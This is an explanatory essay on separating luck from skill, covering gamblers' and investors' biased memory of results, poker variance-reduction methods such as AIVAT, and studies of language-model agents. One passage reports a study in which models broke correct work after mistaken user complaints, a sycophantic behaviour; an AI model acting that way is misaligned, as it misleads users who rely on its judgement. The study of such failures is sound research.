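A poker player who wins 5 bb/100 will see a loss at about 46% of checks made every 300 hands, but at only 27% of those made every 10,000. If losses tempt the player to quit or change strategy, checking less often could stop them from abandoning a good strategy after bad luck. But a losing player who rarely checks will lose more money before finding out that the strategy is bad. Checking less often is therefore good advice only for someone who has other reasons to think their strategy wins.

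### Lessons that language models write after bad luck

Some systems built on language models write lessons after completing a task and read them before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) examines whether bad luck affects later decisions through these lessons. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two interchangeable tools. A log showed how often each tool had worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

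Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used one of the tools and assigned the run's outcome, either a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. Its instructions were adapted from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, and asked for different kinds of lesson after successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. In other versions, the session received an irrelevant note or the lesson from a run with the opposite outcome. The study covered 11 models and about 90,000 choices, and Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting the data.

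In a typical log, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it should have made almost no difference to which tool the models chose. Yet after the better tool failed by chance, models with the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% for models with either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run.

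With tools like the ones in that log, choosing the worse tool 11.6% of the time would add about three failures per 100 runs. That is a small increase, but the lesson gave the models no new evidence. They almost never chose the worse tool when they saw the failure without the lesson. They also rarely chose it (0.2%) when they read the same lesson after a successful run, so the effect came from the lesson and the reported failure together.

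Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. As in the hot stove effect, bad luck with a good option did more harm than good luck with a bad one. But the cause must be different, because the models could always see the full log for both tools. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may be responsible. After a failure, the model is told to work out what went wrong and how to prevent it, which implies that something should change.

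Some of the switches may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, failures were described in the log as independent, so one failure gave no warning of another. In those tasks, a lesson from a failure raised the share of worse-tool choices by about 4 percentage points compared with a lesson from a success. In the other tasks, where the log had no such description, the increase was 18 points. There, the better tool might still have been broken, and with the success rates above, switching would make sense if the chance of this were more than about 28%. That seems high for a tool described as operational in the prompt, but since switching could have been reasonable in these tasks, only the 4-point effect is clearly a mistake.

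Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time. One lesson Claude Opus 5.5 wrote described a failure as "expected variance" and recommended keeping the tool with the better record. One by Qwen 3.8 Max recommended trying the other tool immediately after an error. This could be good advice within a single run, but in the next session the model applied it to a new run and so chose the worse tool.

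Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions. The first added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second used identical instructions after successes and failures, and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the six most affected models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

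| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
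| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Asking for a judgement of the decision helped less than might be expected. Similarly, people who say that outcomes shouldn't count still let them affect their ratings. The second change helped more on average, but it combined shared instructions with the option of changing nothing, so it isn't clear which made the difference. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

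The test was also easy for both changes, because every failure in the study was meaningless. Nakayashiki acknowledges that the same instructions might stop a model from learning that a tool has really broken. Other limits are that the tasks were artificial, and that each model read one lesson once and named a tool without running it. Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so a poor result could come from how it wrote them or how it read them. No version mentioned the failure a second time without giving advice, so the repetition itself might account for some of the effect.

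In a related experiment, *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested whether models do better if they record their reasons before they hear any criticism. The method comes from Annie Duke's advice to write down what you believe, and how sure you are, before you know the outcome. Five Gemini models listed their main claims, the checks behind them and their confidence, then read a user's complaint about their work. In one coding test, mistaken complaints led the models to break correct work in 9% to 28% of cases without the record, and in 0.2% or less with it. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little. A complaint is different from an unlucky result, since the person making it may have found a real error, but the timing seems likely to matter in both cases. A record made beforehand preserves the original reasons,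 so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them after someone has complained.

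## How people remember wins and losses

In most of these experiments, people saw their results and made their next choice within minutes. Someone deciding whether to keep a poker or betting strategy has to judge months of results, and without written records they rely on memory. If they remember wins more often or more favourably than losses, which psychologists call *selective recall*, they will overrate the strategy.

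Forgetting losses is in one respect a worse problem than luck. Luck affects an average less as the record grows, but habitually forgetting one loss in ten distorts the average by the same amount however many results there are.

### Checking gamblers' answers against their accounts

Online bookmakers record every bet, so researchers can ask customers how much they have won or lost and check their answers against the records. For *Accuracy of Self-Reported Gambling Frequency and Outcomes*, Heirene, Wang and Gainsbury (2021) worked with an Australian sports and race betting site, which emailed a survey to 40,000 customers. The survey included a question about their net result over the last 30 days (everything they had collected minus everything they had staked), with two worked examples. The customers didn't know their answers would be checked.

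Of the 514 people who gave a figure, two were exactly right and 21 (4%) were within 10% of the true amount. The median customer had lost 82 Australian dollars, but the median answer was a gain of 5 dollars. The table groups the people who gave a wrong figure by whether they had actually lost or made money.

| | Lost money (396 people) | Made money (116 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a better result than the true one | 333 (84%) | 50 (43%) |
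| Reported a worse result than the true one | 63 (16%) | 66 (57%) |
| Were wrong about whether they had won or lost | 174 (44%) | 18 (16%) |

Poor memory alone, without any bias towards remembering wins, could explain part of this pattern. People who have little idea of their result may guess that they roughly broke even, which makes losers underestimate their losses and winners underestimate their winnings. Most people in both groups did underestimate. But the losers were nearly three times as likely as the winners to be wrong about whether they had won or lost overall, so their answers also seem to lean towards good news.

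People also forgot many of their bets. The median customer had placed 50 bets and reported 30. If someone loses an average of 8% of each stake and forgets 40% of their bets, wins and losses alike, their remembered loss will be 40% too small, but they are unlikely to remember a gain.

People can remember their bets accurately and still overstate their results because, as Heirene and colleagues point out, they calculate results in different ways. Someone who stakes $100 and collects $80 has lost $20, but may report the $80 as winnings. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2023) describes an older test in which people read about a gambler who set out with $120, won $60, then lost $100 and went home. When asked how much the gambler had spent, 64% gave the net loss of $40 and 17% answered $120.

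The Australian survey also treated losses as negative numbers, so a customer who lost $200 and typed 200 would have seemed to report a $200 win. That is an error of $400, or twice the loss. Three-quarters of the people who underestimated their losses were off by less than about 1.6 times the loss. Missing minus signs could therefore explain at most about half of the 174 losers who seemed to think they had won.

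Some people may remember their losses but not want to admit them. Jamieson, Mushquash and Mazmanian (2022) surveyed 115 gamblers. Most said they didn't exaggerate their own wins, but that other gamblers misled people about their losses for social reasons. Presumably at least some were wrong about themselves or about the others. Embarrassment should matter less in an online survey than in conversation, though it could still affect the answers.

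In the Australian survey, 65% of bettors (333 of 514) underestimated their losses. The share may be quite different for bettors in general, because fewer than 2% of the invited customers opened the survey and those who answered seem to have been fairly regular bettors.

### Why other account studies disagree

Gamblers in a Norwegian study seem to have remembered their losses much better. For *Self-Reported Losses Versus Actual Losses in Online Gambling* (2016), Auer and Griffiths surveyed customers of Norsk Tipping, the state-owned gambling operator, and compared 1,335 answers about losses in May 2015 with the operator's records. The median reported loss was 1,000 kroner and the median actual loss was 1,027. The researchers classed 74% of the answers as correct.

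The 74% comes from a very loose test. An answer counted as correct if it was off by no more than the player's average monthly loss. For a player who usually loses 1,000 kroner a month and lost 1,000 in May, any answer from breaking even to losing 2,000 would be correct. An underestimate would count as wrong only if the player claimed to have won.

The same test makes it hard to tell whether players more often overestimated or underestimated their losses, because most underestimates fell inside the margin. By Auer and Griffiths' definition, 17% of players overestimated their losses by more than the margin and 9% underestimated them. Heirene and colleagues report these two figures the other way round, perhaps because the Norwegian paper labels an overestimated loss "favourable". The median player underestimated their loss by about 15% of their average monthly loss, a much smaller error than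 in Australia.

The test can't explain another difference between the two groups. Only 32 of the 1,242 Norwegians who had lost money (3%) said they had won, compared with 44% of the Australians in the table who had lost money. Of the 71 Norwegians who had made money, 53 said they had lost.

One likely reason is that the Norwegians were asked directly whether they had won or lost, so nobody could turn a loss into a win by leaving out a minus sign. All of them had also played online casino games that month, and people may find it easier to accept losing at games of pure chance than at sports betting, where a loss reflects on their judgement. Also, 93% of the Norwegians had lost, so anyone who couldn't remember would probably have been right to guess that they had lost. The surveys differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

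An earlier study is harder to use because later papers disagree about what it found. *Accuracy of Self-Reported Versus Actual Online Gambling Wins and Losses* (Braverman, Tom and Shaffer, 2014) was the first to compare individual gamblers' answers with their accounts, using customers of the European site bwin. According to its abstract, 34% to 40% gave answers that were too favourable, depending on the game and the period. Heirene and colleagues put the figure for the same study at 51% to 56% of 773 participants. According to Auer and colleagues, half of the study's 2,259 participants overestimated their losses.

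The customers answered separately for each type of gambling, so one summary may describe single games and the other each person's total. Until this is resolved, the study is poor evidence for either direction of error. It gives better evidence of the size of the errors. Only 13% of customers came within one average bet of their true result over three months, and 7% over twelve months. People who reported gambling problems made larger errors, but these weren't consistently too favourable or too unfavourable.

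Santos, Heirene and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers’ Understanding of Past & Future Spending*, asked 154 customers of a large Sydney club how much they had won or lost on its gaming machines in the last 30 days. Nine (6%) gave an answer within 10% of their actual result. 45% underestimated their losses and 31% overestimated them, a more even split than in the betting study. The overall difference between reported and actual results was not significant by the strict standard the researchers had set in advance.

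However, at least half of the people counted as overestimating their losses had no recorded loss. The club had no record of any play that month for 43 of the 187 people in the full sample, although they had all said they played. The researchers entered their results as zero. Some of them may have played without using their membership cards. If so, a person who correctly remembered losing $200 would be counted as overestimating the loss.

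Most of the machine players also greatly underreported their total winnings (71%) and their total spending (66%). Machines add small wins to the player's credit, and the player usually bets them again. Someone who puts in $50 and plays until it is gone may have bet $500 and won $450 along the way. If they report spending $50 and winning nothing, both figures are wrong by the machine's count, but the net loss of $50 is right. These players, at least, don't seem to have remembered every win and forgotten their losses.

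If the difficulty lies in adding up many small results, people should estimate a simpler total more accurately. Auer and colleagues tested this by asking online casino customers how much they had deposited in the last 30 days. They conclude that the 639 people in their final sample estimated the amount fairly accurately, although those who had deposited more were more likely to underestimate it.

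Before the analysis, though, the researchers removed everyone who answered zero. All the customers in the data had paid in something, so these answers were wrong, and they made up more than half of the 1,563 records. Many probably came from people who clicked through without trying. But any that were sincere were the largest underestimates in the data, and leaving them out makes the customers' memories seem more accurate than they were.

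### Investors and their biggest trades

When a gambler recalls only a total, it isn't clear whether they forgot some losses or remembered them as smaller than they were. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Walters and Fernbach (2021) separated these two mistakes by asking about individual trades.

In one study, 411 American investors recalled the returns on the two investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2019, then checked their statements and answered again. For the most important investment, they remembered an average return of 44.1% but reported 39.8% after checking. For the second, they remembered 40.6% and then reported 33.5%.

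The second study asked 144 investors to list up to ten trades that had made the most difference to them in the first half of 2020, first from memory and then from their statements. The trades they listed from memory had returned an average of 29.6% by their own account, compared with 21.6% for those they listed from the statements.

A little over half of this gap came from distortion. When the same trade appeared on both lists, the average investor remembered its return as 4.4 percentage points better than it was. The rest came mainly from forgetting. Investors left out 39.7% of their losing trades when they worked from memory, but only 29.9% of their winning ones. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size of each trade, its return and how long ago it ended.

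On average, these investors expected to beat the S&P 500, an index of American shares, by 8.8 percentage points over the next year. An investor whose memories were one standard deviation more flattering than average expected to beat it by about 17.6 points. People who forgot more of their losses were also more confident, and they traded more often, which tends to cost investors money.

The link could also run from confidence to memory. Investors who are sure of their talent may fill gaps in memory with guesses that fit that belief. Or some people may exaggerate both their past returns and their prospects to impress others. Walters and Fernbach argue against such a common cause because investors who distorted their returns were not much more likely to forget their losses (the correlation was 0.13). This is only weak evidence, since two rough measures of the same tendency can also have a low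 correlation.

### Remembering a chosen stock after a week

In an experiment, researchers control what people see, so they can check people's memories against it. Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2025), in *Investor Memory*, had students in Hamburg choose between a safe bond and a risky stock. The stock was equally likely to be a good one, which gained in 60% of periods, or a bad one, which gained in 40%. The students watched the stock's results for 12 periods, each shown for two seconds. The researchers then asked some students how many gains and losses they had seen, and asked others a week later without having warned them.

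On average, the students who had chosen the stock and answered immediately reported 0.27 too many gains and 0.28 too few losses. After a week, they reported 0.89 too many gains and 0.73 too few losses. Gödker and colleagues averaged the students' percentage errors, which gave 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred.

The 23% is somewhat misleading because the same error is a larger percentage for people who saw fewer gains. A student who saw three gains and remembered four overestimated by 33%, while one who saw eight and remembered nine overestimated by 12.5%. About six of the twelve results would normally be gains, and 0.89 is about 15% of six.

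Even one misremembered result can change a decision here. Each gain is 1.5 times as likely to come from a good stock as from a bad one, and each loss is 1.5 times as likely to come from a bad one. After five gains and seven losses, the probability that the stock is good is 31% (odds of 1 to 1.5²). A student who remembers one of the losses as a gain counts six of each and should put the probability at 50%.

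After a week, the students overestimated this probability by about 8 percentage points on average. They then had a chance to invest again. Of those who decided after a week, 42% kept the stock when the bond was the better choice, compared with 21% of those who decided immediately.

The gains in this experiment were also much larger (11 to 15 euros) than the losses (1 to 5 euros), and larger amounts may be easier to remember. In a second experiment, with students at Oxford and Berkeley, gains and losses were the same size. After a week, people who had chosen a stock remembered too many gains, as in the first experiment, but the error was only 0.36 of a gain out of twelve results.

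This second experiment also tested whether choosing the stock affects recall. Some students chose between two risky stocks, while others got one of the two at random. A third group also chose a stock but could earn 50 pounds or dollars, instead of 8, for perfect recall. The table gives the average error in the number of gains students recalled. The figures for immediate recall are the error after a week minus the reported effect of the delay.

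| Group | Immediately | After a week | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the stock | −0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Got the stock at random | −0.31 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Chose the stock, large reward for accuracy | −0.21 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The experiment leaves open whether choosing a stock makes people remember its results more favorably. Gödker and colleagues conclude that people show the bias only when they have made an active choice, because the error of 0.18 among the students who hadn't chosen could easily be due to chance. But the delay shifted both groups' answers by almost the same amount. The students who hadn't chosen started lower, having reported too few gains immediately after seeing them. By a rough calculation, the difference of 0.18 between the two groups after a week is also smaller than its standard error.

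The third group was meant to show whether people lose their memories of bad results or only suppress them. If a large enough reward makes people accurate, the memories must still be there. The error fell from 0.36 to 0.11, but again this drop could easily be chance. The reward had a clearer effect among people who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire, lowering their error by about half a gain, but not among the others. This fits the idea that people suppress results that hurt their pride, though this finding depends on dividing the sample in two.

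Gödker and colleagues also describe a theory that attributes selective recall to association instead of pride. In this theory, people most easily remember experiences that resemble their present situation or mood. Both theories predict that a winning player will mostly remember wins. A losing player should still mostly remember wins if pride is the cause, but should remember earlier losses if association is. Association could therefore make a sound strategy look, after a bad week, as if it had never worked.

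### Losses that people remember but don't count

In 1983 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported that people who bet on sport remembered their losses better than their wins, which is nearly the opposite of selective forgetting. They were still too optimistic about their betting. According to Auer and colleagues, the bettors spent more time explaining away their losses than their wins, discounted the losses and "bolstered" the wins.

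Explaining away a loss can make it more memorable, because people tend to remember what they have thought about. A bettor who wins has no reason to ask why, but one who loses may go over the late penalty or the injured striker several times. That bettor may then vividly remember a bet that "should" have won, and no longer treat the loss as evidence of poor judgement.

This could also explain why Gilovich's bettors differ from the students in Hamburg. Twelve numbers shown for two seconds each give people nothing to explain, so they have no story to help them remember a loss. It may also help explain the betting accounts. A person asked for their total could remember a painful loss well and still leave it out, or remember the painful losses and forget dozens of small ones.

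This explanation works less well for Walters and Fernbach's investors. There is as much to tell about a bad trade as about a bad bet, yet the investors forgot losing trades more often than winning ones. Perhaps investors can avoid thinking about a failed trade by not looking at it, while a bettor usually watches the match to the end. That is only a guess, and the results may also differ because the studies asked different people different questions.

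Poker would be a good place to study this because players can blame a loss on bad luck, often correctly, as when aces lose to kings. They may well remember such hands for years. But none of these studies tested how well poker players remember unlucky losses, or whether they remember lucky wins equally well. Walters and Fernbach mention earlier research in which experienced poker players overestimated their future performance. They suggest biased memory as a possible reason but don't test it.

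A player with a perfect memory can still misjudge their results if they explain away unlucky losses but not lucky wins. Suppose a player is 300 big blinds behind for the month. That includes three hands in which they lost 100 big blinds each with aces against kings, and three in which they won 100 each with kings against aces. If they count the three unlucky losses as wins, their result improves by 600 big blinds, and they appear to be 300 ahead. If they also count the three lucky wins as losses, they are back to 300 behind.

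### Looking up past results

The obvious remedy is to look at the record. In a third study, Walters and Fernbach recruited 366 investors through online forums. Half looked up the returns on the two stocks that had most affected their portfolios in 2018. The other half looked up the two sectors they had invested in most, which did not show how well they had done.

The investors who had looked up their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year, while the others expected to beat it by 9.2. All of them knew that a few participants would receive $500 to invest. They had to say how many trades a month they wanted at $1 each. Those who had looked up their returns planned to trade less, asking for an average of 13.2 trades, compared with 16.4 in the other group.

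Looking up two stocks removed about a third of the excess confidence. The researchers accept that it may have done so by lowering people's opinion of themselves rather than by correcting their memories. The reason may not matter much to someone deciding how much to trade, but it would matter to an investor with good returns, because a correct record would support some of their confidence.

Gödker and colleagues tested more directly whether a reminder helps, with 487 people in Britain. A week after choosing one of two stocks and watching its results, participants could bet up to 100 points that they had chosen the better one. Among those who had chosen the worse stock, people relying on memory bet 46.3 points on average, while people who could see all twelve results bet 31.5. The reminder reduced mistaken bets but did not eliminate them.

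Auer and colleagues describe a study by Wohl and others in which 649 gamblers estimated how much they had won or lost over three months and then learned the true figures from their loyalty-card accounts. Those who had underestimated their losses spent less over the next three months. Some of this drop may be regression to the mean, because, at least in the Australian data, people who had lost more were more likely to underestimate their losses.

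Auer and colleagues told casino customers how far off their estimates of their own deposits had been. Deposits fell afterwards, but customers who had been wrong did not clearly cut theirs more than those who had been right, so learning about the error itself seems to have made little difference.

Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) argue in *Disposed to Be Overconfident* that investors judge their skill by counting how many stocks they have sold at a gain and how many at a loss. Investors tend to sell winners and hold on to losers, so this count leaves out the losing stocks they still own and makes them look better than they are. Among clients of a Dutch bank, those who had sold more stocks at a gain than at a loss rated their own performance higher, even when their portfolios had done no better.

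The same researchers then ran an experiment in which a computer chose to sell winning stocks for some people and losing stocks for others. Both groups had picked almost the same number of good stocks (5.80 and 5.76 on average), but the people whose winners had been sold were more confident in their ability. The effect did not require forgetting, because participants could see the gains and losses on their unsold stocks throughout.

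Counting winning sessions can mislead a poker player. Someone who stops early when ahead and keeps playing when behind might win 50 big blinds in each of seven sessions and lose 150 in each of the other three. They have won 70% of their sessions but lost 100 big blinds overall. The total result, together with the number of hands played, is more useful than the share of winning sessions.

### A losing record that looks like a winning one

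This example applies the recall rates from these studies to an invented player. The player plays 100 sessions of 300 hands and finishes each one 100 big blinds ahead or behind. They win 46 sessions and lose 54, for a total loss of 800 big blinds, or 2.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The table shows what they would remember at three recall rates.

| Recall rates | Wins remembered | Losses remembered | Apparent result in big blinds |
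|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect memory | 46 | 54 | −800 |
| 23% too many gains and 10% too few losses, as in the first experiment by Gödker and colleagues | 56.6 | 48.6 | +800 |
| 6% too many gains and 6% too few losses, roughly as in their second experiment | 48.8 | 50.8 | −200 |
| 30% of gains and 40% of losses forgotten, as in Walters and Fernbach's second study | 32.2 | 32.6 | About −30 |

At the first experiment's rates, the player remembers a profit equal to the real loss. Anyone who wins more than about 42% of such sessions would believe they were ahead. At the other two rates, the player remembers a loss much smaller than the real one, and in the last row it is so small that they would probably say they had broken even. The investors also remembered their returns as better than they were, which could easily have turned this small loss into a remembered profit.

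Nobody knows whether people remember poker sessions the way they remember twelve numbers on a screen or their ten biggest trades, so a poker player's rates could be higher or lower than any of these.

If the rates did apply, playing longer would make the player more certain of the wrong answer. Over 100 sessions, the standard deviation of the total is about 1,000 big blinds, so luck could easily explain either the real loss of 800 or the remembered profit of 800. Over 1,000 sessions with the same share of wins, the real loss is 8,000 big blinds and the standard deviation is only about 3,200. The written record would then be strong evidence that the strategy loses, but the player would remember a profit of 8,000, which would seem to be equally strong evidence that it wins.

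## Methods that score the decision instead of the outcome

A complete written record removes the need to rely on memory, but the results in it still mix luck with skill. In poker, where the odds of every card are known, players and researchers can remove much of the effect of luck from the results without changing the average. This is harder outside card games, where people judging a decision apart from its outcome have to estimate the odds themselves.

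### The all-in adjustment

Suppose again that two players each stake 100 big blinds before any shared cards appear, one with aces and the other with kings. The player with the aces has an 82% chance of winning 100 and an 18% chance of losing 100. The *all-in adjustment* credits that player with the expected value, +64, regardless of the result. After a win, this removes 36 big blinds of good luck, and after a loss it removes 164 of bad luck. The luck removed averages 0.82 × 36 − 0.18 × 164 = 0, so over many hands the adjusted total has the same average as the real one but varies less. A player who holds the aces in this situation ten times and wins six has made 200 big blinds but gets credit for 640.

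The adjustment corrects only for luck in the cards dealt after the last bet. It doesn't correct for the luck of who got the aces, so the player with the kings has an adjusted loss of 64 even if staking the money was sensible. It also doesn't apply to the many hands in which nobody goes all in.

The adjusted result also depends on when the players bet. Suppose they bet little at first, then stake everything after a king comes among the first three shared cards. The aces then win only about 9% of the time, so the player holding them has an adjusted loss of 82 big blinds, even though the same unlucky king caused the loss.

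### Why a poor estimate still gives the right average

The all-in adjustment is a simple case of a *control variate*, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the result and whose average is known. Subtracting its departures from that average removes noise. The best version of this correction leaves a share of the variance equal to one minus the squared correlation between the control variate and the result (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*). With a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, so about a fifth as many hands give the same precision.

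The quantity can be a rough guess. Suppose a *baseline*, meaning a rule for estimating what a position is worth, gives the aces +60 if they win and −20 if they lose. Weighted by the true odds, its average guess is 0.82 × 60 − 0.18 × 20 = 45.6. The correction is this average minus the guess for the actual result, which is −14.4 after a win and +65.6 after a loss. The table shows the effect of this baseline and two others.

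| Baseline's guesses (win, loss) | Adjusted win | Adjusted loss | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +100 | −100 | +64 | 77 |
| +100, −100 (exact) | +64 | +64 | +64 | 0 |
| +60, −20 (rough) | +85.6 | −34.4 | +64 | 46 |
| −100, +100 (backwards) | +136 | −264 | +64 | 154 |

Even the backwards baseline gives the right average, because the corrections average zero when weighted by the true odds. A bad baseline only makes the results noisier. The method requires knowing the true odds, and the guesses must be made before anyone sees the cards.

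### Playing the same cards twice

In *duplicate play*, two players play a deal, then swap seats and play the same cards again. If the seat with aces loses 100 big blinds to a lucky king both times, each player wins 100 once and loses 100 once, so the luck cancels. Softmax uses such pairs of deals in a poker test for language models.

In duplicate play, the luck cancels fully only if both players act alike. Suppose Ann loses 100 big blinds with the aces, then gets the kings in the second deal and folds them after losing 20. Folding was the better play against aces, because staying in would have cost 64 on average. But Ann finishes 120 behind, because if she had stayed in, a king would have come and won her the pot. Billings and Kan raise this problem in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* and add that duplicate play can't assess an individual human player, who would recognise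 the repeated hands.

### Judging with all the cards face up

Since 2001, Billings and Kan had used a tool that examined each decision directly, comparing every bet with the best play for someone who could see all the cards. They found it unreliable and explained why with a hand of two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

Alfred held an ace and a king, and Betty held a seven and a six. With one shared card to come, Alfred had a pair of kings and Betty had nothing. Alfred bet, and Betty called 2 units to win a pot of 12. Only four of the 44 unseen cards could give her the winning hand, but the last card was a four, which gave her a straight. Alfred bet again, Betty raised, Alfred called, and Betty won 11 units.

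The effect of the lucky card is easy to measure. Before it fell, Betty's share of the 14-unit pot was worth 4/44 × 14, or about 1.3 units, and afterwards it was worth all 14. The last bets are harder to score. Judged with the cards face up, Alfred's final bet was a mistake, but he had no way of knowing about the straight, and most good players would have bet too. If a tool penalises this bet, Alfred can avoid the penalty only by playing the same hand differently depending on cards he can't see. Anyone with a strong second-best hand should lose money even with reasonable play.

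Billings and Kan therefore built DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (the D is for Darse, Billings's first name). It compares each player's bets with those a sensible baseline player would make in the same situation. The baseline player would presumably also have bet Alfred's kings, so losing that bet would count little against Alfred. The tool ignores much of the context, such as what Betty had learned about Alfred's habits, but it treats both players alike. Billings, Kan and three colleagues later proved that the tool's long-run average matches the players' real winnings.

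### AIVAT

DIVAT was designed for one two-player game. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more general method that also removes the luck in a player's own random choices. Good poker strategies include such choices because a player who always bluffed with the same hands would be easy to read. A program that calls half the time, for example, is lucky if it happens to call when the opponent is bluffing.

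AIVAT starts from the real result and adds a correction for every chance event, such as the deal of a card, and for every move by a player whose strategy is known, usually a program. Each correction is the baseline's average estimate before the event or move minus its estimate afterwards. The opponent's moves get no correction because their probabilities are unknown.

For example, in the small game between Rose and Colin, each puts $50 into the pot, and Rose, who wins a showdown only with a spade, may bet $100 more. Suppose Colin is a program that calls half the time, and the baseline assumes that Rose plays at equilibrium. The hand is then worth −$100 to Colin if Rose has a spade and +$50 if she doesn't. A quarter of the cards are spades, so his average is +$12.50.

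If Rose bluffs without a spade and Colin folds, he loses $50. Calling would have won him $150, so his two options averaged +$50, and the correction for his unlucky choice is 50 − (−50) = +$100. The correction for Rose's card is 12.50 − 50 = −$37.50. His adjusted result is −50 + 100 − 37.50 = +$12.50. It is also exactly +$12.50 in every other hand that can occur at equilibrium, while his real results have a standard deviation of about $78.

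If Rose mistakenly gives up with a spade, Colin wins $50. The correction for her card is 12.50 − (−100) = +$112.50, which makes his adjusted result +$162.50. That is $150 above his average, which is the amount Rose's mistake cost her. A single hand is enough to show the mistake here, though the baseline is never this accurate in real poker.

AIVAT also averages over all the hands with which the program could have made the same moves. The opponent couldn't see the program's cards, so the opponent would have acted the same way against any of those hands.

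### What AIVAT showed about real matches

Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to score DeepStack, a program that played 44,852 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against 33 professionals. They report that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this cut reduces it by a factor of about 44 (1/0.15²). DeepStack won 49.2 ± 22.0 big blinds per 100 hands in chips and 48.6 ± 4.0 after the adjustment. Based on those margins, the reduction is somewhat smaller, a factor of about 30.

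The adjustment mattered most for individual players. Eleven professionals completed all 3,000 hands, and three finished ahead of DeepStack in chips. After the AIVAT adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and its lead was statistically significant against ten. Dmitry Lesnoy, for example, won 8.7 bb/100, but his adjusted estimate was a loss of 41.1 ± 13.8. In a separate series of 28 short tournaments, DeepStack won 14 and lost 14. The adjusted estimate of its chance of winning was 59%, with a margin of less than two percentage points.

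AIVAT is less effective with a poor baseline. In a toy poker game with a baseline suited to both players, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using one player's strategy. When the opponent instead called or raised at random, the baseline no longer fit, and the same version removed 75%.

Pluribus, a program for six-player hold'em, lost money but still scored well. Over 10,000 hands against human experts, it lost 7.0 bb/100, with a standard error of 8.8. Its AIVAT score was +4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Kim and Sandholm say this showed that Pluribus was superhuman. The evidence was good but not overwhelming. The score was 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is enough for a one-sided test at the usual 5% level but just short of the 1.96 needed for a two-sided test.

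### Fixing the baseline first

Researchers can misuse these methods by choosing the baseline after seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this by tuning a baseline to make the adjusted results in the Pluribus data vary as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other baselines, they could "prove" that any player they chose had won or lost. Any baseline gives the right average, but only if nobody fits it to the cards it will correct.

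They also suggest giving less weight to hands for which the baseline's estimates are uncertain. This lowered the standard error for Pluribus from 9.9 to 7.5 bb/100, so the same precision would take 43% fewer hands. That comparison overstates the benefit, because the unadjusted results had a standard error of 8.8, and the reduction from that figure is about 27%. The weights can also bias the average if they are related to the results, although the estimated bias here was small.

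Another mistake is to stop a match as soon as the result looks convincing, which makes false alarms more likely. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated 2,000 players with no real edge and checked each one's results after every hand, from the 30th to the 5,000th. An ordinary 95% confidence interval excluded zero at some point for 61% of the players. The median false alarm came after 59 hands.

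They use a *confidence sequence*, an interval wide enough to remain valid however often the results are checked, so an evaluator may stop at any time. They combine it with AIVAT and fit the baseline using only hands played before the one being corrected. On 71,439 hands played by language models, reaching a margin of one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without the adjustment as with it.

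The figure of 74 needs some caution because a precision of one big blind per hand, or 100 bb/100, is far too coarse to detect a typical winning player's edge. The interval behind it is also approximate, and in the simulation it gave false alarms for 10.4% of players instead of the intended 5%. With a stricter type of interval, the saving was only 1.37 times. Still, the approximate interval detected a real edge of 10 bb/100 within 5,000 hands in 81% of simulated cases, usually after about 1,000.

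### Two ways to rank language models

In 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em against each other for five days at PokerBattle.ai, with a $20 big blind and $100,000 each. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports that they played 3,799 hands.

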